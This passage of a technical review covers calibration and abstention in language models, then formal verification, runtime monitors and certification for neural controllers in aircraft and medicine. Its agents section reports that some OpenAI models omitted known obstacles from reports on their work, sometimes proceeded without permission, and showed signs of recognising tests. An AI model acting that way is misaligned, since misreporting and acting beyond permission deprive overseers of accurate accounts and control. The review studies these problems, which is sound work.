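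The result for phrases depends on the model that judged how much confidence they expressed. Tao and colleagues checked this judge only in a small experiment. It tended to assign low confidence to answers that ignored the instructions. Small models gave many such answers, and many were wrong, so their high AUROC had little to do with expressing doubt.

More accurate models didn't always have better confidence estimates. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B got 67% of the questions right, about 15 percentage points less than GPT-4.1, but its confidence estimates were among the most reliable on all three methods. Calibration and discrimination were nearly uncorrelated across models when the researchers used phrases to measure confidence. Discrimination was better in subjects such as maths and physics than in law and history, with an AUROC more than 10% higher on average.

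Tao and colleagues left agreement between repeated answers out of their main comparison because it takes a lot of computation. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) included it. The study collected 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions from up to 20 openly available models, most of which wrote out their reasoning before answering. Agreement was the best calibrated method. The models' stated confidence was systematically biased and only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

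A developer who can generate several answers to each question therefore has good reason to check whether they agree. Kalai and colleagues tested the version that needs the least computation, which abstains when two answers differ. The case against stated confidence is less general, because Müller and colleagues tested models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models in use.

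### Hard questions and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence of 11 models with their accuracy on six sets of questions. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. The team published its analysis plan before running the study, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

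That average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On easier questions about science and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Subtracting nine percentage points from every confidence figure would correct the average but worsen the underconfidence on the easier questions.

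These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed another, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability for any guess. On average, the models stated 34% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

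Some models barely adjusted their confidence to the difficulty. For every 10-percentage-point fall in the best achievable score, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by almost exactly 10 points, so its stated confidence stayed about the same. The overconfidence of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, rose by only half a point. The five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six others.

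In several cases, the reasoning models were also newer or larger, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Tao and colleagues provide a closer test using Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning switched on or off. Reasoning improved the models' confidence estimates at every size.

People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues attribute this to noise. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it will fall too little when questions get harder and rise too little when they get easier. This explanation doesn't require people or models to have a general tendency to overrate themselves.

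In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the stated confidence of 12 models exceeded their accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points on a standard set of tasks and 42 on a hard set. The gap was wider on the hard set for every model. When the researchers asked models about their ability instead of their confidence, the average gap on the standard set fell to 14 points.

### Effects of post-training

After pretraining a language model on text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after this post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters were well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. This result led many people to believe that post-training ruins calibration.

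Müller and colleagues repeated the test on open models and found that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, concentrates nearly all the probability on one letter. They call this polarisation and distinguish it from overconfidence. An overconfident model might give 80% to answers that are right 65% of the time and 60% to answers that are right 45% of the time, whereas a polarised model gives nearly 100% to almost every answer it picks. Models with further training in reasoning showed the same effect, though for some providers reasoning seemed to reduce it.

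Tao and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3 models. The post-trained versions had better calibration and discrimination than the base versions on all three methods tested, including token probabilities. But Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response, while Müller and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter. Tao and colleagues also gave every model a long prompt with formatting rules, which base models often follow poorly. Müller and colleagues chose prompts that base models could handle and forced every model to return a valid letter. Post-training may therefore make the answer letter's probability less well calibrated while making models better at expressing doubt in words.

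The effect of post-training on calibration also depends on what the training rewards. Michael and colleagues suggest that if human raters prefer confident answers, a model trained on their ratings will learn to sound confident. Rewarding only right answers can also worsen calibration, as noted earlier. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that adding the Brier score to the reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The loss of calibration in the GPT-4 report is therefore better evidence about the training methods of that time than about post-training in general.

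### Stating doubt and acting on it

A model's confidence helps a user only if someone acts on it. Wang and colleagues, cited earlier for finding that models rarely respond to penalties, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. A right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models still answered nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that they mostly got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

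Applying the correct threshold from outside the model helped, but all ten models still scored below zero on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, so each would have done better by never answering. Wang and colleagues report that, after adjusting for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to −0.004. The models' stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89%, with an ECE of 0.50. Its confidence was useful for ranking answers, but not accurate enough to use directly when the penalty for mistakes was high.

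*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about whether models use their confidence. The researchers first measured the model's confidence without letting it abstain, then let it abstain and tested whether the earlier confidence predicted its choice. They also altered the model's activations to see whether its choices changed. In a final test they told the model which confidence threshold to apply, whereas Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. The two results are compatible if models use some internal measure of confidence when deciding whether to answer, but fail to adjust their threshold when the stakes change.

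The confidence a model reports may not be an estimate of whether its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing what would follow. It then saw its answer and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted this choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

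Across eight models, the AUROC for predicting the choice was 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no such difference. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. Gemma 4 stated a confidence of exactly 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one set of questions, which made the number useless.

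Kumaran tested whether this pattern could arise from a single noisy estimate of correctness, which the model reports as its confidence and which makes it abstain whenever it falls below a fixed level. Stated confidence would then predict abstention almost perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have been noise, but it still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64), though not correctness (median 0.49).

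The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the evidence about correctness. This assumption is reasonable for models that answer immediately, but less reasonable for reasoning models, whose uncertainty may arise at any point in a long chain of reasoning. In four of seven comparisons on reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

Kumaran recorded Gemma 4's activations immediately after it answered, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. A probe on these activations predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

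Stated confidence may therefore be closer to a measure of how likely the model is to keep its answer rather than abstain. That likelihood is related to correctness, since every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But "90% confident" may not mean that the answer has a 90% chance of being right.

### Announcing a scoring scheme

Developers can try to influence whether a model answers or abstains through the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0.4. They also asked for a confidence figure and added five short principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so a model should answer only when 2p − 1 is above 0.4, or p is above 70%.

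The researchers used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess. They could then check whether the model had abstained on questions it would have got wrong or had just answered fewer questions overall.

Without special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and gave 81% of those that would have been right.

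Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a program that answers only when the model's stated confidence is above a cut-off. They set the cut-off so that both methods answered the same number of questions. I-CALM did 28.7% better on average across three models on a measure that combines withholding wrong answers with keeping right ones. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with 32% of its answers wrong under the cut-off and 36% under I-CALM.

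The announced points provide another way to judge the results for GPT-5 mini:

| Method | Questions answered | Answers wrong | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53% | −0.05 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.34 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 0.37 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | – | 0.40 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 0.45 |

I-CALM greatly improved the model's score, but the model would have scored higher by never answering. Simply telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain worked best by this measure. But the same instruction made a small Llama 3 model abstain on 99.8% of questions, so a prompt that works for one model can make another useless.

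Zong and colleagues found that the points for abstaining affected their models more than any other part of the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave no points for abstaining and changed only the penalty for mistakes, which may explain why their models mostly didn't respond to the scoring scheme when Zong's did. A perfect decision-maker would respond to either, because both raise the confidence needed to justify an answer. Language models may respond more readily when a prompt presents "I don't know" as a success. The two studies also used different questions and mostly different models, which could also explain the different results.

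### Thresholds with a guarantee

A separate program, rather than the model, can decide which answers to accept, using a confidence cut-off with a statistical guarantee. The calculation described earlier gives an upper limit on the error rate among answers that pass a given cut-off. The program picks the cut-off that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit within a chosen target.

Researchers tested a method that accepts a language model's answer only if its confidence passes a cut-off. They tried it on seven models with several measures of confidence, using both open questions and questions with fixed options. The error rate among accepted answers stayed within the chosen limits. The method works even when confidence is badly calibrated, because it uses confidence only to rank answers. But if right and wrong answers have similar confidence, there may be no cut-off that meets the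 target error rate, and the system will then have to abstain on every question.

The guarantee also requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the old ones. A threshold that a hospital sets using common illnesses would offer no guarantee for rare ones. This failure is likely to be dangerous because confidence falls too little as questions get harder (the hard-easy effect), so too many wrong answers will pass the threshold.

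### Questions that have no answer

Every question in the experiments so far had a right answer. Users also ask questions that rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or concern something nobody knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include such questions. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at declining to answer, and training in reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average. The decline occurred even in maths and science, the subjects developers train reasoning models on most.

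This need not conflict with the better calibration of reasoning models on LifeEval and MMLU-Pro, because estimating the chance that an answer is right is a different task from noticing that no answer exists. A maths problem with a missing number has no right answer for a model to be confident in, and training that rewards only final answers gives a model no practice in stopping without one.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but often fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable. Better training or prompting could therefore help them abstain without giving them new knowledge, and the paper proposes a method for doing this.

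Models show the same weakness in medicine. Researchers took 500 multiple-choice medical questions and removed the correct option from each, so the only proper response was to abstain. In other versions, they added wording that made the clinical picture less certain. As uncertainty grew, the models' accuracy fell but their confidence didn't fall to match, so they made more high-confidence mistakes. Models varied widely in how often they abstained, and some kept choosing a wrong option with high confidence. Removing the correct option makes the test artificial, but doctors often have to act before they have all the relevant results.

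### Scores of current models

Most of these studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken. AA-Omniscience, a public test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, allows a more recent comparison. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models have no access to search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that it is better to abstain than to give a wrong answer. The score is

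100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is what a program would score by always saying "I don't know". GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude, 39% compared with 36%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

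Scores rose quickly over the following year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page later listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

Part of the improvement comes from models knowing more. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the new questions right, well above any model's accuracy in 2025. But its net score of 46 means it also got about 22% wrong, so when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right. With its net score of 54, that implies it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

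The test subtracts one point for each mistake, which may be too lenient for law or medicine. If it subtracted nine points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. This assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if the prompt stated the higher penalty. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiments mostly didn't. A user who can check every answer might still prefer Fable, because it answers more questions correctly.

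The rate of wrong answers among failures is a poor measure on its own, because a model can achieve a low rate by abstaining on nearly everything. At one point MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%.

AA-Omniscience measures whether models answer or abstain, not their stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether current models are well calibrated. But it shows that language models can avoid frequent guessing. The best models now combine broad knowledge with far fewer wrong answers than a year earlier, although models with similar net scores still differ greatly in how they achieve them.

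### Agents and long tasks

Agents use language models to carry out long tasks, such as repairing a program or preparing a financial report. An agent may take hundreds of actions, but the user often sees only a summary at the end. The user needs to know whether the agent finished the work and what went wrong.

In November 2026, OpenAI found that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes this finding from the system card, OpenAI's published account of its safety tests. On most alignment tests, both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

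This fault differs from miscalibration because it concerns known failures. An agent that searches for a file and gets an error message doesn't need to estimate a probability, because its record of the task already includes the error. It could state well-calibrated confidence in every figure of a financial report and still not mention that it never found the sales data for March.

OpenAI had met a related problem two months earlier, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), it did so partly because the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had and hadn't done. The model also sometimes went ahead with work without asking permission. GPT-6.2 Astra's reports may also be less honest in ordinary use than in tests of this kind. The system card that Mowshowitz quotes reports that it showed more signs than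 GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

Question-answering studies are still useful to developers of agents. They show that models carry information about their own likely errors, that results depend on how researchers extract it, and that a model may not act on it. An agent that needs a fact during a task faces much the same decision as a model in AA-Omniscience, which must either answer or abstain, but the agent can also look the fact up.

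The studies measure confidence in single answers, which doesn't show how reliably an agent will complete a task with many steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a calibrated 99% confidence in each. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Real agents can do better than this by testing their work and correcting mistakes, or worse if an early misunderstanding affects every later step.

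Abstention is also more complicated for an agent. Declining to answer a factual question changes nothing, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had never started or had carried on. The agent can also pause to ask the user, undo its last action or finish only part of the work, and a single confidence threshold isn't enough to decide between these options.

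Measuring calibration on long tasks directly would require many completed tasks, each with the agent's stated chance of success and a reliable judgement of the result. A benchmark can mark thousands of short answers automatically, but a person may need hours to judge one large piece of software. If the hard-easy effect also holds for long tasks, agents will be most overconfident on tasks near the limit of their ability, which are also the hardest to judge reliably. Developers can more easily test whether agents leave obstacles out of their reports, by removing a file, letting the agent work and checking whether its final report mentions the missing file.

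## Evidence from aircraft, robots, vehicles and hospitals

When a network helps to steer an aircraft, each output changes what the network sees next. If it estimates that the aircraft is a metre further left than it really is, the controller steers right, and the camera takes its next picture from further right. Such errors may cancel out, or they may move the aircraft to a position where the network performs badly. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) examined a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. The vision network caused most of its safety violations near the runway's edges. The results also differed between the two sides of the runway, because the camera sits on the right wing. Average accuracy over separate photographs would not have revealed either problem.

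### Following the whole loop

The ACAS Xu proofs described earlier cover one piece of advice at one moment, while closed-loop verification covers a whole run. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as positions and speeds, and bounds the commands the network could give in any of them. It then uses the equations of motion to bound the states that could follow, and repeats both steps until the end of the run. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system stays safe throughout the run from every starting state in the first set.

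The bounds tend to widen with each step. Suppose an aircraft starts up to 1 metre to either side of the centreline, and its controller halves that distance every second. After ten seconds the aircraft is within a millimetre of the line. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic represents the offset as a range from −1 to 1 metre and the correction as a range from −0.5 to 0.5, but it doesn't record that the correction always opposes the offset. It adds the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5 after one second. After ten seconds the bound is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 metres either side, which is too wide to be useful.

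Better tools write each later state as a formula in the starting state plus a small error term. If the network's correction is always within 1 centimetre of half the offset, the next offset is half the last one, give or take 1 centimetre. The accumulated error never exceeds 2 centimetres, because each step halves the old error before adding a new one. But if each step enlarged the old error by 10% before adding another centimetre, as can happen with something unstable like a balanced pole, the error term would grow to more than 1,300 metres in 100 steps. The verifier can also cut the starting set into small pieces and follow each one separately, but every additional quantity that varies multiplies the number of pieces.

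### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems, and one of its categories covers neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks, all mathematical models of machines. Some benchmarks have several variants, so there are 23 problems in total.

| Tool | Problems reported | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
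|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

One of CORA's proofs covers only part of the required starting set. The table counts a problem about a rotating body as proved, as immrax's developers do, although the competition's own table marks it as disproved.

All four tools proved, in at most 3.2 seconds of computing each, that a car with a neural cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. It was much harder to prove that a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) climbs to a set height. CORA took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control systems, split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved the property only after each starting range was shrunk to a hundredth of its width.

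Two benchmarks remain unsolved as stated. One is a pole balanced on a moving cart. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds must account for 500 decisions. CORA completed the proof after reducing each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving under 3% of the original set by volume. The other is a spacecraft that must obey a speed limit as it approaches a docking target. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its bounds grew too large to prove the property. JuliaReach proved it for half the required range of starting speeds in each direction.

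Five of the seven disproved problems come from VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder, descending towards it, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. At the two fastest rates of descent, an aircraft starting 129 feet above the intruder would be within 100 feet of it after two seconds, even with the strongest climb the model allows. The specification was impossible to meet in those cases, so the failures are not evidence about the network. At the second-slowest rate, the property held if the pilot responded to each advisory with the middle permitted acceleration and failed if the pilot responded with the worst.

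Proofs are also specific to the controller's update rate. Three tools proved that a neural controller brings a pendulum into the required range when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. When immrax modelled the same controller as reacting continuously, it found a run that misses the range.

Training for verifiability helped with controllers, as it does with classifiers. On a robot navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

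These controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, and the set of solved problems barely changed from 2025. By contrast, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an industrial taxiing network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters, which takes in images of 360 by 200 pixels. Besides handling a network this large, verifying the aircraft and network together would require specifying which images the camera could produce at each position, in every light and weather. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) identifies modelling the camera and network as the main challenge in analysing such an aircraft.

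### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Engineers can avoid following a system step by step if they find a suitable certificate, a function whose properties guarantee good behaviour for all time. A Lyapunov function V certifies stability. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

V(next state) < V(state), except at the target.

For the aircraft that halves its offset y every second, V = y² works because V falls to a quarter of its previous value each second. The aircraft must therefore approach the centreline.

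A barrier function B certifies safety. It is zero or negative for every starting state and positive for every unsafe one, and it can't change from the first kind of value to the second:

if B(state) ≤ 0, then B(next state) ≤ 0.

Suppose wind can also push the aircraft up to half a metre sideways each second, and the aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the line. Let B = |y| − 2. If the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line, halving its offset and adding the wind puts it at most 1.5 metres away, so B stays negative. An aircraft that starts within 2 metres therefore stays within 2 metres, however long it taxis. The verifier only has to check one step, so no error accumulates.

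Finding the function is difficult. For complicated systems, researchers often train a second network to serve as V or B and use a verifier to search for states that break the conditions. They add these counterexamples to the training data and repeat until none are left. The verifier then has to handle the controller, the certificate and the physics together. The 2025 VNN-COMP proofs that a simulated drone settles towards its target were of this kind. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) explores checking certificates while the system runs. This could help when an advance proof would take too much computation, but a check that fails in mid-flight is useful only if the system has a safe fallback.

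### Monitors and fallbacks

Runtime assurance gives a machine a safe fallback. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s and has three parts. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine. A monitor watches for danger, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the monitor detects any. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same arrangement to machines that use large AI models to perceive and plan. The paper notes that the fallback doesn't have to do everything the main controller does. A car's fallback might only be able to pull over and stop.

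The proof can then leave out the network's inner workings, but it has to cover the switch to the backup, because stopping doesn't help if the alarm comes when the car is already too close to a wall. The monitor also has to detect the danger. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists monitors that check whether a network's outputs are plausible and consistent, and others that directly check the aircraft's state, such as its position on the runway. It also raises the question of whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are simpler to verify than the network. They usually can if a reliable sensor measures the danger, but often can't if the camera network is the only part that can detect it, because the monitor then has to check whether the network is right.

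### A taxiing aircraft in the rain

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, tackled this harder case in a flight simulator. A network uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. They trained it on 40,000 images from clear mornings. The aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the centreline. When heavy rain starts, the network's estimates go wrong at once, and without a safeguard the aircraft runs off the runway. The fallback is to brake to a stop, which requires only the aircraft's speed, measured by a sensor that is assumed to be reliable.

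The designers decide how much camera error the normal controller must tolerate, in this case 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. This restricts normal driving, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the aircraft needs 15 metres to stop and brakes in a straight line. Even when the camera shows it pointing straight ahead, it may be 7 degrees off course and drift 15 × sin 7°, or about 1.8 metres, sideways before it stops. The camera's position estimate may also be wrong by 1.3 metres, so in this case the controller must keep the estimated offset below 6 − 1.3 − 1.8 = 2.9 metres.

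The real controller makes a new normal plan and a new braking plan at every step. Both begin with the same command, so the braking plan is still usable after the aircraft carries out that command. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the aircraft follows the braking plan it already has, because the latest camera estimate may be worthless.

Sinha and colleagues prove that this aircraft always stays within its limits if four conditions hold:

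- A safe braking plan exists at the start.
- The speed readings are correct.
- The equations of motion and the assumed limits on disturbances are right.
- The alarm sounds no later than the first camera error beyond the tolerance.

The proof involves no probabilities and applies to any camera network. The uncertainty estimate matters only for the last condition.

To meet it, they use a second network that compresses each image and tries to rebuild it. It learned from the same clear mornings, so it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, and the size of its error serves as the warning score. Conformal prediction sets the threshold, but successive images from one run are too closely related to count as exchangeable. The researchers therefore record only one score per run, at the moment when the camera error first exceeds the tolerance. They set the threshold low enough that only a small share δ of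 these scores fall below it. The chance of missing a fault is then at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + D,

where n is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault. D measures how much the faults in use differ from those in calibration, from 0 for no difference to 1. With 49 recorded faults and δ = 8%, the limit is 10% plus D.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more with the same mix of weather, so D was zero. The share of missed faults stayed within the limit at every setting, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms even at a limit of 5%. With the limit set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed, so fewer than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

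D is the weak point, because nobody can calculate it for conditions they haven't seen. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tested another failure detector for a taxiing network, with a fallback that slows the aircraft or switches to GPS. Yellow lines on one test runway caused the network to fail, and the detector predicted those failures poorly because no runway in its training data had such lines.

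This method alone also cannot show that a risk is very low. Limiting the chance of missing a fault to 1% requires at least 100 recorded faults, and limiting it to one in a billion would require about a billion. Aviation authorities commonly set one in a billion per flight hour as the target for catastrophic failures. If faults are rare, the overall risk is lower than the chance of missing one, but engineers would then have to show how rare they are.

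Some tasks allow a more direct check on the camera. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that locates several known points on a runway and gives a calibrated uncertainty for each. The system then applies a test, adapted from satellite navigation, that compares redundant measurements. It rejects the estimate if no single aircraft position fits all the points to within their stated uncertainties. Calibration matters because the test would accept bad estimates if the uncertainties were too large and reject good ones if they were too small. The test can still miss errors that agree with each other, as they might if the network located all the points on the wrong runway.

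### Real flights and systems in service

Researchers have tested learned controllers and safeguards in real flights, but they have seldom flown a learned controller with both a proof and a calibrated monitor. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) reports flying a real drone with a small neural controller. The network has 15 inputs, two layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs, and four outputs that set the motors' thrust. It fits in 50 kilobytes of memory and takes about 93 microseconds per decision, or 138 for the whole control cycle. The drone flew much as it had in simulation. It got its position from an external motion-capture system, so the flight did not test onboard vision or a fallback. But the controller is about the size of those in ARCH-COMP, so networks that small can control a real machine.

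Crewed flights gave more mixed results. Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that kept learning in flight and was meant to compensate for damage. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), tests with simulated control-surface faults showed a slight improvement in pitch control but also occasional rolling oscillations as the pilot and the system reacted to each other. In 2009 NASA began a new project with more emphasis on simple designs and verification.

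Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flight tests of a safeguard carried on a drone, separate from its unverified autopilot. The safeguard estimated risk during the flight and could start an emergency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot. The tests concern flights over cities, where a drone has few safe places to land.

The clearest example of this arrangement in regular service is the automatic ground-collision system on many US Air Force F-16s, which contains no neural network. It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. This is good evidence that a monitor and fallback can work in practice, but here the "untrusted controller" is a human pilot, and the system can detect the danger from a terrain map and the aircraft's own motion.

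Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes comparisons of their crash rates with those of human drivers. These rates reflect the whole service, including its maps, sensors, remote staff and choice of routes, so they can show that the cars are safe but not how much any proof or confidence estimate contributed.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Existing rules for aircraft software rely on engineers writing down what each part should do and tracing every line of code to a requirement, but a trained network has no lines that can be traced this way. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a standard measure of test coverage is also uninformative for networks. Engineers normally check that their tests exercise every part of a program, but a single input exercises every neuron in a network to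 some degree, so one test can give 100% coverage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance. Developers must define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They must test the network on independent data, give measurable limits on how much worse it may do on new inputs, and show that it is robust to small changes. They must also document the training and ensure that the network behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks that finish learning before use, and will not accept them in functions at its two highest assurance levels, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

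Most of this is still guidance or a proposal. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, the agency published a draft of its third concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The earlier papers covered AI that assists people or works with them, and the new draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026).

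The standard that developers would use to meet such requirements is also unfinished. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their slides from August 2025 gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a report on reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

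This framework allows formal verification but does not generally require it. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied its use in a joint report of April 2023. Their test case was a network that maintenance staff would use on the ground to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. EASA says the project gave concrete evidence that formal methods can help check a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It also says the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs, which would include most camera systems.

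EASA may also accept checks on a tool's outputs instead of its network. In its 2026 paper, the agency suggests that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual cases. It agreed with Collins on how to show that a small network that recommends cruising altitudes meets existing rules. They chose this function because it has little effect on safety, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 overview of its work mentions no approved system.

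### Passing uncertain scans to clinicians

In hospitals, the usual fallback is a doctor. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published a system in *Nature Medicine*, called CoDoC, that decides when to use this fallback. CoDoC works alongside an existing AI model that scores scans for signs of disease. It learns from past cases with known outcomes for which scores the model has been more reliable than clinicians. It accepts the model's answer for those scores and passes the other scans to clinicians. The scores needn't be calibrated, because CoDoC learns from the past cases how reliable the model is in each range of scores.

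The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from the UK, where two specialists normally read each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false alarms with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI models, so the benefit depends on the model. The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the system's decisions. It didn't measure how well doctors would read scans if they saw only the difficult ones, or how often the system would fail after a hospital bought a new scanner.

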